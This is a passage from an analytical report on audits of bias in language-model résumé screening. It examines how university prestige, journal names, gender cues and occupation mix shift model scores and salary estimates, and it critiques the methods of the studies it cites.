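| Scenarios | Prestige effect | Country effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarships | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| **Hiring** | **0.160** | **0.187** |
| Business loans | 0.278 | 0.264 |
| Health research grants | 0.125 | 0.097 |
| Development proposals | 0.201 | −0.007 |

It is too early to conclude from this that either country or prestige matters more when a model screens applicants. Each university received only 72 scores in the hiring tests, from six scenarios, three names and four models. If those scores were whole numbers, which is consistent with the published averages, the reversal comes from Framingham's total being just two points higher than UNAM's.

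The two effects add up to MIT's lead over Guayaquil, which is 0.347 points for hiring. That is a total of 25 points over 72 pairs of applications, or about one point lost for every three candidates from Guayaquil.

All six hiring scenarios are for research scientists, whose university indicates something about the laboratories, supervisors and research training they had. The same model might give less weight to where an accountant or a sales manager studied. The scenarios also name the university's city, so the name Guayaquil could affect a model's score even if the model had no information about the university there.

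Country can affect a score even without a university or a name. Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, had language models evaluate transcripts of job interviews from India and Britain. The Indian transcripts scored lower even after the researchers anonymized them, and they linked the gap to features such as sentence complexity and vocabulary variety. Changing the names on the Indian transcripts to suggest another gender, caste or region had no significant effect. But the Indian and British transcripts come from different people, so some of the gap may reflect the quality of the answers.

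### *Nature* and a little-known journal

The third experiment compared MIT with Guayaquil again and also varied where the candidate had published. One version named *Nature*, among the most selective scientific journals, and the other named *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning* (NCML), a small open-access journal.

| | *Nature* | NCML | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIT** | 7.971 | 6.225 | 1.746 |
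| **Guayaquil** | 7.822 | 5.694 | 2.128 |
| **Difference** | 0.149 | 0.531 | |

The journal changed the score by 1.937 points on average, 5.7 times as much as the university, which changed it by 0.341. The journal's effect was large in every model, from 0.88 points in Llama to 2.94 in Claude Haiku. The university's effect was no longer statistically significant for Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache call the larger difference for Guayaquil a "rescue effect", because a paper in *Nature* helps a candidate from an obscure university more than one from MIT. They also suggest that the difference may arise because MIT candidates with a *Nature* paper already score near 8 and have less room to rise. The same numbers could equally mean that an MIT degree reduces the harm from a weak publication.

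In the first experiment, which did not vary the journal, the average score was 7.76 for MIT and 7.46 for Guayaquil. Applications with a paper in *Nature* scored 0.2 to 0.4 points above those averages, and applications with a paper in NCML scored 1.5 to 1.8 points below them. If the applications were otherwise comparable, the models mainly penalised NCML and only slightly rewarded *Nature*.

That penalty is hard to attribute to prestige alone. Neutrosophic logic, which Smarandache founded, gives every statement separate degrees of truth, indeterminacy and falsehood. A publication in this field could make a candidate for a health research grant look like a poor fit, whatever the journal's standing. A paper in *Nature* has also passed unusually demanding review, so the candidates' credentials are not identical, as they are when only the names differ.

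The choice of materials also reflects the researchers' own positions, since Leyva-Vázquez edits NCML and works at the University of Guayaquil. The researchers disclose the editorship and note that the results do not make the journal look good. They have also published their code and data, so others can repeat the experiment with a mid-ranking journal, which would be more informative than one at either extreme.

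### Other experiments with universities and degrees

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a better design for isolating prestige, but they tested scientific papers instead of résumés. They paired universities in the same state, Harvard with Bridgewater State University in Massachusetts and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. They attached these universities and 40 invented names to ten published papers and had GPT-4o-mini evaluate every combination of paper, name and university 50 times.

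When GPT-4o-mini acted as a journal editor, a less prestigious university lowered a paper's quality score by about 1.0 percent. When it acted as a specialist reviewer, the penalty was 0.6 percent, and the share of papers it recommended rejecting rose from 6.7 to 7.2 percent, a barely significant increase. The average effects of gender and race on the quality scores were 0.3 percent or less.

The same model, GPT-4o-mini, scored MIT candidates 2.6 percent higher than Framingham candidates in the experiment on prestige and country. The penalty was smaller here, possibly because the model had a whole paper to judge and relied less on the university's name. An employer who gives a model detailed work samples might also see a smaller effect than one who gives it a short profile, but nobody has tested this with the same candidates.

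To look for the assumptions behind the penalty, Howell and colleagues also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 academic CVs for the same names and universities. The CVs for people at Harvard and Stanford listed more publications and citations, and showed tenure far more often. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive universities. A screening model with similar associations could credit a Harvard graduate with achievements that the résumé doesn't mention.

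Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice* had several models select and rank candidates for 385,395 Chinese job advertisements, and varied gender, grades and university prestige independently. An elite degree helped women less than men, with a coefficient of −0.066. If that coefficient is in log-odds, the usual unit for selection decisions, an elite degree raised a woman's odds by a factor about 6 percent smaller than a man's. The coefficient does not measure how much an elite degree helped either sex.

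In the French experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues varied the level of the degree but not the university. Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered a developer's score by 0.06 points, far less than the gap between MIT and Guayaquil. Other details affected Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores much more. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, having no track record on the platform by 1.2 points, and having expertise in a closely related technology instead of the required one by 0.3 points.

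Gemini 2.0 Flash was also one of the four models in the MIT experiments, where its gap between MIT and Guayaquil was 0.37 points. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a degree from Guayaquil instead of MIT seems to have lowered a candidate's score about as much as a slightly wrong technical skill.

Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates from HBCUs over those from Georgetown and Emory, so a preference for MIT doesn't mean that models always favour the higher-ranked university.

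### When 0.3 points costs an interview

How much a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 points matters depends on how close together the candidates' scores are and how many of them get an interview. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $s$, and the cut-off lies $z$ standard deviations above the average. If a candidate's university costs $g$ points, the chance of reaching the cut-off is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(z+\frac{g}{s}\right),$$

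where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Hoffmann and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.3 points among developers whose experience and skills varied widely. The table compares that with an invented pool of similar candidates, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Spread of scores | Interviewed with no penalty | With a 0.2-point penalty | With a 0.3-point penalty |
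|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points | 50% | 44% | 41% |
| 1.3 points | 10% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| 0.6 points | 50% | 37% | 31% |
| 0.6 points | 10% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

A 0.3-point penalty gives an impact ratio of 0.82 when the pool is varied and half the candidates get an interview, but 0.37 when the candidates are similar and only a tenth do. Vacancies for research scientists can easily resemble the second case, since most applicants have a doctorate and few get an interview.

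When scores are whole numbers, an employer's cut-off can make the effect even larger or remove it. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.433 for MIT and 7.133 for Guayaquil in the first experiment. If it had given only 7s and 8s, 43 percent of the MIT applications and 13 percent of the Guayaquil ones would have scored 8. An employer with a cut-off of 8 would interview more than three times as many candidates from MIT as from Guayaquil, while one with a cut-off of 7 would interview everybody.

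## When a university's name is evidence and when it is bias

Four small models scored MIT candidates 0.2 to 0.3 points above otherwise identical candidates from less famous universities. Unlike a preference for a candidate's name, this may not be a bias, depending on what "MIT" adds to the information in the rest of the résumé.

Employers have good reasons to care where someone studied. Selective universities admit people with strong grades and test results, so their graduates were good students before they arrived. These universities may also teach better. A degree can be informative even if the university taught nothing useful. In the signalling theory that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, employers can use a demanding qualification to identify able people because others find it too hard to be worth obtaining.

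But admission depends on more than ability. Family income and the quality of local schools affect who applies and who can afford to attend, so a degree from an obscure university is weak evidence that its holder could not have earned one from a famous university. Access also differs by race and class, which makes the university a proxy for both. A résumé already lists much of what a good university is supposed to provide, so an evaluator who rewards a candidate's programming skills and then adds points for a university known for good programmers counts those skills twice.

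A simple model shows how much weight the university deserves if the only aim is an accurate estimate. Let graduates of a university have an average ability of $\mu$, and let individuals vary around it with variance $\tau^2$. The rest of the résumé suggests an ability of $x$, with an error of variance $\sigma^2$. If everything follows a bell curve, the best estimate is

$$(1-w)\,x+w\,\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

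Suppose the average is 8 at one university and 7 at another, $\tau$ is 1, and a candidate from each has a résumé that suggests 7.5. If $\sigma$ is also 1, then $w$ is 0.5 and the estimates are 7.75 and 7.25. If detailed work samples reduce $\sigma$ to 0.5, then $w$ falls to 0.2, and the difference between the candidates shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.2. An evaluator who adds the full one-point difference between the universities in both cases is double counting.

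Accuracy doesn't settle whether the practice is fair. The two candidates may be equally able, and one still scores lower because of who else attended that candidate's university. The same formula would put weight on an applicant's race wherever groups differed on average in some measured skill, but US employers may not use race even then. Anyone who defends using university rank needs to show that it predicts performance and also explain why using it is acceptable.

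### What employers do

The University of Michigan's *African-Americans with ‘elite’ college degrees have little advantage in job market* (2015) summarises a field experiment in which S. Michael Gaddis tested how much an elite degree helps Black and White job applicants. Gaddis applied for jobs online as more than 1,000 invented candidates, each with a degree from either an elite university (Harvard, Stanford or Duke) or a less selective state university (Massachusetts-Amherst, California-Riverside or North Carolina-Greensboro). The table shows how often employers responded.

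| | Elite university | Less selective university |
|---|---|---|
| White candidates | nearly 18% | more than 11% |
| Black candidates | 13% | less than 7% |

The headline is misleading because an elite degree added about 6 percentage points to the response rates of both Black and White candidates, nearly doubling the rate for Black candidates. The advantage of Black candidates with elite degrees was small only in comparison with White candidates from the less selective universities. The jobs for which employers responded to Black candidates also paid about $3,000 less than those for White candidates.

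The racial gap of about 5 points was similar at both levels. If employers passed over Black applicants only because they doubted the quality of their education, a Harvard degree should have removed much of the gap. The gap did shrink a little in relative terms, with the impact ratio rising from about 0.6 to just over 0.7.

Callbacks are an imperfect measure of what employers value, because an employer may not pursue a candidate who seems likely to turn the job down. Gaddis's experiment could therefore understate the appeal of an elite degree. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, avoided this problem by asking 72 employers to rate separately how interested they were in hiring each candidate and how likely the candidate was to accept. Each employer rated 40 résumés it knew were invented. In return, the researchers sent it the résumés of ten real students who matched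 its ratings, so careless answers would have produced poor matches.

All the invented candidates attended the University of Pennsylvania, so the experiment can't measure the effect of a university's name. It does show how much employers distinguish between candidates from the same university. An extra grade point, such as a 4.0 average instead of a 3.0, raised employers' interest by about 2.2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. An internship at a prestigious firm had the same effect as an extra 0.41 grade points, and adding a second, ordinary internship had the same effect as 0.21. Listing four more technical skills made no difference, perhaps because anyone can list them.

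A summer job as a barista or cashier didn't measurably help either, although a student who needs the money may have no alternative. So employers who recruit at an elite university still reward experience that richer students can more easily afford.

Kessler and colleagues also found that a prestigious internship raised ratings more for White men than for other candidates. They found some evidence that employers hiring in science, engineering and mathematics discriminated against White women and minority men. Wharton's *About the AER Study*, the researchers' summary, puts the penalty for women and minority candidates at 0.22 grade points.

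### How well rank predicts performance

Employers who prefer elite graduates may misjudge them. A research team wrote in the NZ Herald that it followed 28,339 students from 294 universities in 79 countries for two months as they worked on business consulting projects in international online teams. Their universities ranged from the top 10 to about 20,000th in the Webometrics world ranking. Higher rank predicted better performance, "but only to a degree".

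The study is valuable because it is large, but a two-month student project is short and differs from a job. The comparison across 79 countries may also reflect differences in language or living conditions that have little to do with teaching. An overall relationship between rank and performance doesn't show whether rank predicts performance among candidates with the same grades, skills and experience, which is what matters for a screening model.

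A real average difference can also say little about two particular people. Suppose graduates of one university outperform those of another by 0.2 standard deviations. If an employer picks one graduate of each at random, the one from the better university does better with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)=0.56.$$

An employer who always chose the better university would be wrong 44 percent of the time.

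### Elite universities in invented profiles

Language models associate good jobs with famous universities far more strongly than the facts justify. For *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, Ranjan and Gupta (2024) had GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet invent 432 profiles of employees at Microsoft, Meta and Google, from software engineers to vice-presidents. They counted each mention of Stanford, MIT, Berkeley or Harvard and divided by the number of profiles. The result was 72.45 percent, compared with 8.56 percent for the companies' real employees on LinkedIn.

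Claude's figure of 72.92 percent can count the same person more than once, so it is not a share of people. An invented engineer with a bachelor's degree from MIT and a master's from Stanford counts twice, which is how GPT-3.5 reached 116.67 percent. Gemini's figure was 27.78 percent.

The comparison with LinkedIn is also uneven. The invented profiles are split equally between entry-level, mid-level and senior jobs, for which the LinkedIn figures are 6.96, 16.58 and 22.87 percent. Most of the real employees are at entry level, which pulls down the overall figure. Weighting the three levels equally gives 15.5 percent, so the models exaggerated by a factor of about five instead of eight. (The baseline itself is uncertain, because the LinkedIn figures for the four universities add up to 6.30 percent, not 8.56.)

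Even a factor of five may not reflect what the models would estimate if asked. Someone inventing one Google engineer might well choose Stanford because it is the most typical university, even while knowing that most engineers went elsewhere. If a model does the same in every profile, Stanford will appear in all of them. Ranjan and Gupta infer that such models could favour elite graduates in screening. But inventing a profile is a different task from scoring one, and these three models are now several generations old.

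### Identical papers and incomplete résumés

In a simulated peer review by Howell and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored identical papers slightly lower when the author's university was less prestigious. The researchers accept that an affiliation can carry real information about resources and track record. But they call the penalty in their experiment a bias because the papers were identical, so "prestige carries no incremental information about the work being evaluated".

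Because the text was identical, the affiliation must have caused the difference in scores. The affiliation could still have been informative, since the model scored each paper separately, without the information that the others were the same. In the formula above, identical text makes the affiliation uninformative only if $\sigma$ is zero, meaning that the model can judge the paper perfectly from its text. That assumption is nearly reasonable for a paper, since the work under review is on the page, although even an expert can't always tell whether someone ran an experiment carefully.

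The assumption fails for a résumé. An employer wants to know how well a person will work, but has only a page or two in which the candidate summarises the past. So $\sigma$ is large, and the university may provide evidence about whatever the résumé leaves out. Two résumés that differ only in the university can therefore deserve different estimates, at least for the sake of accuracy.

Howell and colleagues also reply to the objection that an editor with limited space might sensibly favour a well-known laboratory. They point out that their model evaluated each paper separately and could accept any number. An employer with 200 applicants and ten interview slots has to choose, so this reply, too, is weaker when applied to hiring.

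Two of their results still suggest that the model was not using prestige sensibly. When it acted as a journal editor, the penalty for a less prestigious university was 0.5 percent in the physical sciences, 1.1 percent in biology and 1.7 percent in the social sciences. If the model treated the university as evidence of good laboratories, the penalty should have been largest in biology, where laboratories matter more than in the social sciences. But each field had only three or four papers, so the differences may come from the particular papers.

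The other result is that when the model acted as a specialist reviewer, women did worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. The difference was 0.6 percent in quality scores and 1.6 percentage points in recommended rejections, and both remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A university's laboratories are the same for men and women, so its resources can't explain why its name counts differently for them.

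### Separating qualifications from proxies

If men and women have different qualifications, their scores can differ without any bias in the model. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to measure how much of the difference in scores between groups comes from qualifications and how much from proxies. They built 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education and experience vary with gender, race and age roughly as they do among real workers, whereas paired audits remove these differences.

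The researchers treat education and years of experience as qualifications, and the applicant's name and home state as proxies. Any remaining effect of gender is called direct. Let $Y(g,q,p)$ be the average score of people of gender $g$, if they had the qualifications typical of gender $q$ and the proxies typical of gender $p$. With $m$ for men and $f$ for women, the total effect is $Y(m,m,m)-Y(f,f,f)$, and the direct effect is

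$$Y(m,f,f)-Y(f,f,f).$$

The effect of qualifications is the change in score when only the qualifications switch from women's to men's. The size of that change can depend on whether the proxies have already switched, so Yu and colleagues average the two cases:

$$\tfrac12\big[Y(m,m,f)-Y(m,f,f)\big]+\tfrac12\big[Y(m,m,m)-Y(m,f,m)\big].$$

The effect of proxies is calculated in the same way, and the three effects add up to the total.

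For accountants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored men 1.08 points out of 100 higher than women. The estimated direct effect was 5.25 points in favour of men, qualifications added 2.03, and proxies subtracted 6.21.

The two largest of these numbers are doubtful. The model received only text, which did not state the applicant's gender. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model inferred gender from details such as the name, but an effect that depends on those details should be counted as a proxy effect. Since gender could affect the text only through qualifications and proxies, the true direct effect should be zero. Yu and colleagues report a non-zero direct effect in 49 of 80 cases without photographs.

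Their method probably created it. To keep the estimates stable, they sorted first names into broad groups, such as typically male and typically female, which discards some information about gender. The calculation also needs scores for men with typically female names, and there are very few such men. With so little data, the method can't reliably separate the effect of gender from the effect of names, and errors in the two estimates tend to cancel out.

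Adding the direct and proxy effects together avoids most of this problem. The table shows this sum for software developers, and positive numbers favour men.

| Model | Total | Qualifications | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.19 | +2.76 | −1.57 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.23 | +1.42 | −1.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.03 | +1.63 | −1.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.66 | +2.71 | −2.05 |

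All four models gave men more points for their qualifications but favoured women in everything else, which fits the preference for women in most recent audits of names. GPT-4o-mini treated men and women almost equally overall, but only because the two effects cancelled out.

Gender can also affect the score through a photograph, so a direct effect makes sense for résumés that include one. When the researchers added generated portraits to the résumés, the direct effect of gender grew noticeably in 8 of 20 comparisons.

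The schools in these résumés are fictional, so the experiment doesn't test prestige. An auditor who used real universities would first have to decide whether a university is a qualification or a proxy, and that choice would largely determine whether the audit finds bias. Treating it as a qualification makes even a huge penalty for an obscure college look legitimate, while treating it as a proxy means that the engineering training a good university provides counts as a proxy too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other classifications are possible. An audit would be more informative if it reported the university's effect separately and compared it with how well the university predicts performance in that job.

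### Estimating the weight of a degree

This comparison requires knowing how much weight a model gives each item on a résumé. Hoffmann and colleagues used regression to estimate these weights for Gemini 2.0 Flash in their experiment with invented freelancers. They varied only the level of the degree, but the same method would work for a university's prestige.

Let $B$ be 1 for a bachelor's degree and 0 for a master's, and let $G$ be 1 for an Arabic man's name and 0 for a European man's. Leaving out the other attributes, the regression is

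$$\text{score}=\alpha+\beta B+\theta G+\phi\,(B\times G)+\text{error}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the weight of the degree for European men, and $\phi$ is the additional weight for men with Arabic names. Suppose European men average 6.50 with a master's and 6.44 with a bachelor's, and men with Arabic names average 6.50 and 6.43. Then $\beta$ is 6.44 − 6.50, or −0.06, and $\phi$ is −0.07 − (−0.06), or −0.01.

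A simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90 percent of the variation in Gemini's scores. For a European man who otherwise matched the project, having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered the score by nearly 0.10 points. The average penalty was smaller, at 0.06 points, partly because the degree mattered less for candidates who also lacked experience. Compared with the penalty for European men, the penalty was 0.011 points larger for men with Arabic names and 0.014 points smaller for women.

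These differences are tiny. If the model scores in whole points, a difference of 0.011 means one lost point for about every 90 candidates. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested dozens of such combinations without mentioning a correction for multiple tests. The pattern matters more than the size because it shows how a model can apply different rules to two groups and still give them the same average score. Among otherwise ideal candidates, men with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than men with European names, but too little experience lowered their scores by 0.071 points less. Across all profiles, the two groups' averages were practically the same.

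The weights also depend on the task and the occupation. Education and names counted for more, relative to other attributes, when the model ranked three candidates at a time than when it scored them separately. The ranking prompt in the appendix is a copy of the scoring prompt, so it is unclear exactly what the model had to do. Women's names significantly lowered the average score for writers of web content but not for developers.

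The degree's weight may partly reflect the school's prestige. The published example of a profile with a master's degree names INSA Lyon, a well-known engineering school, and the researchers don't say which school the bachelor's profiles named. If it was a different one, the 0.06 points combine the effects of degree level and school.

### HBCUs and women's colleges

Some colleges reveal an applicant's race or gender almost as clearly as a name does. A graduate of Smith or Wellesley is almost certainly a woman, and a graduate of Howard is probably Black. A penalty for Howard's lower ranking therefore falls mostly on Black applicants. A model that favors historically Black colleges may be responding to race, as the models that Karvonen and Marks tested probably were.

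The two effects can also cancel out. Iso and colleagues found almost no average difference between HBCUs and the Ivy League in most newer models. These models may have ignored the college, or a penalty for lower prestige may have offset a bonus for the race the college suggests.

Pairing colleges with different applicant names can help separate evidence from bias. Suppose an HBCU and another college are equally selective and offer the same degree, and a model gives these average scores to résumés that are otherwise identical.

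| | Other college | HBCU |
|---|---|---|
| **White name** | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| **Black name** | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Listing the HBCU raises the score by 0.3 points on a résumé with a White name and does not change it on one with a Black name. The college affects the score only when the name has not already suggested that the applicant is Black, so the model is probably responding to race. An increase of 0.3 points under both names would be harder to interpret, because the model might be responding to something else about the college, or responding more strongly to race when two details suggest it.

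Half of this table would make no sense for women's colleges, because a man's name contradicts a Smith degree. A researcher can instead use only women's names and compare Smith with a similar coeducational college nearby, such as Amherst. The name then reveals the applicant's gender in both versions, so any difference in score must come from the college itself or from what the model associates with women who choose it. If an employer deletes names but not colleges, only the Smith résumé still shows that the applicant is a woman.

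## Identity cues beyond the name, and gaps that averages hide

A résumé can reveal gender through a title, pronouns or the way applicants describe themselves, as well as through a name or a women's college. Keita and colleagues changed several of these details together in the experiment that found higher salary estimates for men. The self-descriptions contributed more to the difference than the name, title and pronouns did.

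### Twelve versions of one résumé

The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, a male and a female one for each of six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. Each version has a name with a title such as Mr. or Mrs., a pair of pronouns, and a clause that lists affiliations and sometimes a language. It also includes descriptions that people tend to associate with the candidate's gender, such as "decisive" and "technical lead" for men, or "empathetic" and "people manager" for women. Men and women in the same group have the same affiliations, so the affiliations can't cause a gender gap.

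The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) each evaluated every version in two roles. One prompt described a recruiter who relies on intuition under time pressure and has no training in avoiding bias. The other described a senior expert who uses standard methods to assess pay and has had ethics or fairness training. In separate requests, each model estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

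The table shows how much higher the salary estimates were for the male versions, in dollars and as a share of the average for the female versions.

| Model | As a recruiter | As a senior expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $1,130 (1.4%) | $829 (1.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | $899 (1.2%) | $756 (1.0%) |
| DeepSeek | $1,924 (2.3%) | $1,763 (2.0%) |
| Llama | $2,082 (2.2%) | $2,715 (2.8%) |
| Mistral | $2,088 (2.1%) | $2,301 (2.6%) |

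Before rounding, the gaps range from 0.98 to 2.82 percent. Telling the model that it had fairness training did not remove the gap, which shrank for three models and grew for two. Some of these changes may come from differences in how the researchers ran the two roles. For example, more than 40 percent of Mistral's usable answers in the senior expert role came from a separate run on local computers.

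The male versions also had higher estimates in all six racial and ethnic groups. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the researchers used the same male and female descriptions in every group, so a gap caused by the descriptions alone would also have appeared in all six.

Differences between the groups varied much more by model. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between two groups were significant for GPT-3.5, and none were for Llama. Each group had only one affiliation clause, so the experiment can't separate a response to race from a response to the activities in the clause.

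In another test, the researchers told the models to base the salary only on the name, although the prompt still contained the whole résumé. The gap grew in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. For Mistral as a recruiter, it rose from $2,088 to $4,846. Because the models were told to use the name, the smaller gaps in the table are a better guide to ordinary screening.

### Separating the name from the descriptions

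To find out which details caused the salary gap, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés in Black and White versions. They combined a man's name, title and pronouns with the female descriptions, and a woman's name, title and pronouns with the male descriptions. With the two original combinations, this made four versions of each résumé.

Let $S(h,d)$ be the average salary estimate when the name, title and pronouns belong to gender $h$ and the descriptions to gender $d$. The effect of the name, title and pronouns is

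$$\tfrac12\big[S(m,f)-S(f,f)\big]+\tfrac12\big[S(m,m)-S(f,m)\big],$$

and the effect of the descriptions is

$$\tfrac12\big[S(f,m)-S(f,f)\big]+\tfrac12\big[S(m,m)-S(m,f)\big].$$

The two effects add up to the whole gap, $S(m,m)-S(f,f)$. Suppose the estimate is $82,000 for the all-female version and $84,000 for the all-male version. It is $83,200 with a man's name and female descriptions, and $83,000 with a woman's name and male descriptions. The name, title and pronouns then account for $1,100 of the $2,000 gap, and the descriptions for $900.

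The next table gives the actual effects as percentages of the average salary for the original female versions. A dagger marks the effects of name, title and pronouns that are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All eight effects of the descriptions are significant. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5, so this test covered only four models.

| Model and role | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptions | Whole gap |
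|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41 | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47† | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33† | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19† | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19 | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45 | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99† | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47 | +2.85 | +3.32 |

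In the recruiter role, the name, title and pronouns account for 32 percent of the gap for Mistral, 36 percent for Llama and 59 percent for DeepSeek. In the senior expert role, they account for 54 percent for Llama. Keita and colleagues put the share at a third to three fifths, but that range includes only the significant effects, which tend to be larger. Averaged over all eight rows, the share is about 30 percent.

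The effect of the descriptions is harder to call bias. A technical lead may well earn more than a people manager, and a man given the female descriptions also got a lower estimate. The researchers had a language model generate most of this wording and did not test how people perceived it. If real women describe themselves differently, the gap in practice could be much smaller.

Changing only the name, title and pronouns gives better evidence of a response to gender. In the recruiter role, this changed the suggested pay by between $911 and $1,208 a year for the three models with a significant effect. Yet of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender, ten, including versions of DeepSeek and Llama, favoured women in interview decisions. A model could therefore invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less.

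One possible reason is that the two tasks require different judgments. A model that estimates a salary may be predicting what such a person earns, and women earn less on average. The lower figure might be accurate as a prediction, but if an employer bases an offer on it, the existing pay gap carries over to the new job.

The results say little about the newest models, because several of those in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier.

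### Job lists and written recommendations

An auditor who looked only at the other outputs could reach a different conclusion about the same models. To compare job lists, Keita and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items in both:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

GPT-4o-mini's top five jobs for the male and female versions had an average overlap index of 0.37, which means that the lists typically shared two or three titles. Gender may not account for all of the difference, because the model's answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. The clearer finding is that the model suggested managerial titles slightly more often for men.

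The researchers measured what share of the adjectives in the recommendations expressed warmth, such as friendliness, and what share expressed agency, such as assertiveness. The recommendations for women generally expressed more warmth and less agency.

In the experiment with mixed cues, this difference came almost entirely from the descriptions. The name, title and pronouns significantly affected warmth or agency in only one of 16 tests, where a man's name lowered agency. With Mistral as a recruiter, male descriptions lowered the share of warm adjectives by 5.3 percentage points. Once the researchers removed adjectives that appeared in just one of the two sets of descriptions, the reduction was only 2.1 points, so much of the effect came from the model repeating the résumé's own words.

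### When models write the résumés

Many applicants now use a language model to write their résumés, so one model may write the descriptions that another later evaluates. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan tested both steps in *Automating inequality?*, a November 2026 study in *PNAS*. They had six models generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026).

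The models were more recent than most of those in the salary experiment: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that they more often portrayed women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a separate program still identified the assigned gender 81 percent of the time.

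On average, the models gave men's and women's résumés almost the same scores. But in occupations where women hold at most 10 percent of the jobs, women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men. Where women hold more than 80 percent of the jobs, they scored higher than men by about the same amount.

Both writing and scoring the résumés contributed to the gaps. The models scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed the stated gender, and the scores also depended on the wording the models had chosen for men and women. Detailed information about education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped, but the bias in scoring remained.

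In a hiring simulation, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first selection. That gives an impact ratio of 0.90 if half the men pass, but 0.52 if a tenth do.

The pay recommendations, however, did not balance out. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6 percent less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large real pay gaps, the difference could reach $186. When only a name indicated gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 tended to recommend more. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes another study, from Harvard and MIT, in which salary advice for the same candidate changed with gender across 86,000 AI responses.

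An instruction to be gender-neutral barely changed the results. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, notes in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that an instruction to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent. That increase is many times the gap the instruction was meant to correct.

Carrasco Farré also argues that earlier studies contradicted each other because gender gaps run in opposite directions in different occupations. This can explain why an audit of mostly male-dominated jobs would find a penalty for women, while one with a balanced mix would find no overall gap. But the models in Rozado's experiment preferred women in all 70 occupations, which opposite gaps can't explain. Still, that preference was stronger in female-dominated occupations, so both studies found that women do relatively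 better where more women already work.

The average may also have changed over time. An earlier version of the work, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), reported that models discriminated against women, particularly in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. The average was near zero two years later, plausibly because the models were newer, but the team may also have changed its methods.

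### How two opposite gaps disappear

Suppose an auditor puts a woman's name and then a man's on each of 100 electricians' résumés and 100 nurses' résumés. The employer interviews everyone whose résumé scores at least 7.

| | Women's average score | Men's average score | Women interviewed | Men interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 6.8 | 7.1 | 40% | 52% |
| Nurses | 7.1 | 6.8 | 52% | 40% |
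| **Both together** | **6.95** | **6.95** | **46%** | **46%** |

The overall score gap and callback gap are zero, and the impact ratio is 1. Within each occupation, the ratio is 0.77.

Using a realistic mix of applicants doesn't reveal the problem either. If 900 men and 100 women apply to be electricians, and 900 women and 100 men apply to be nurses, the employer interviews 508 of the 1,000 women and 508 of the 1,000 men. But the model still puts women who want to be electricians and men who want to be nurses at a disadvantage, which would help keep occupations segregated.

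A study should publish the score gap for each occupation, with its confidence interval and the number of résumés, along with the share of each group selected. Some of the gaps may be due to chance, since tests at the 5 percent level in 98 occupations would produce about five false positives even if the model had no bias.

The samples also become small. The 35,280 résumés in the Bocconi study amount to 360 per occupation, or 60 from each model if the researchers divided them equally. Some gaps would look large by chance, so a study should also estimate how much the true gaps vary. Let $d_j$ be the measured gap in occupation $j$ and $s_j$ its standard error. If the errors are independent, the variance of the true gaps is approximately

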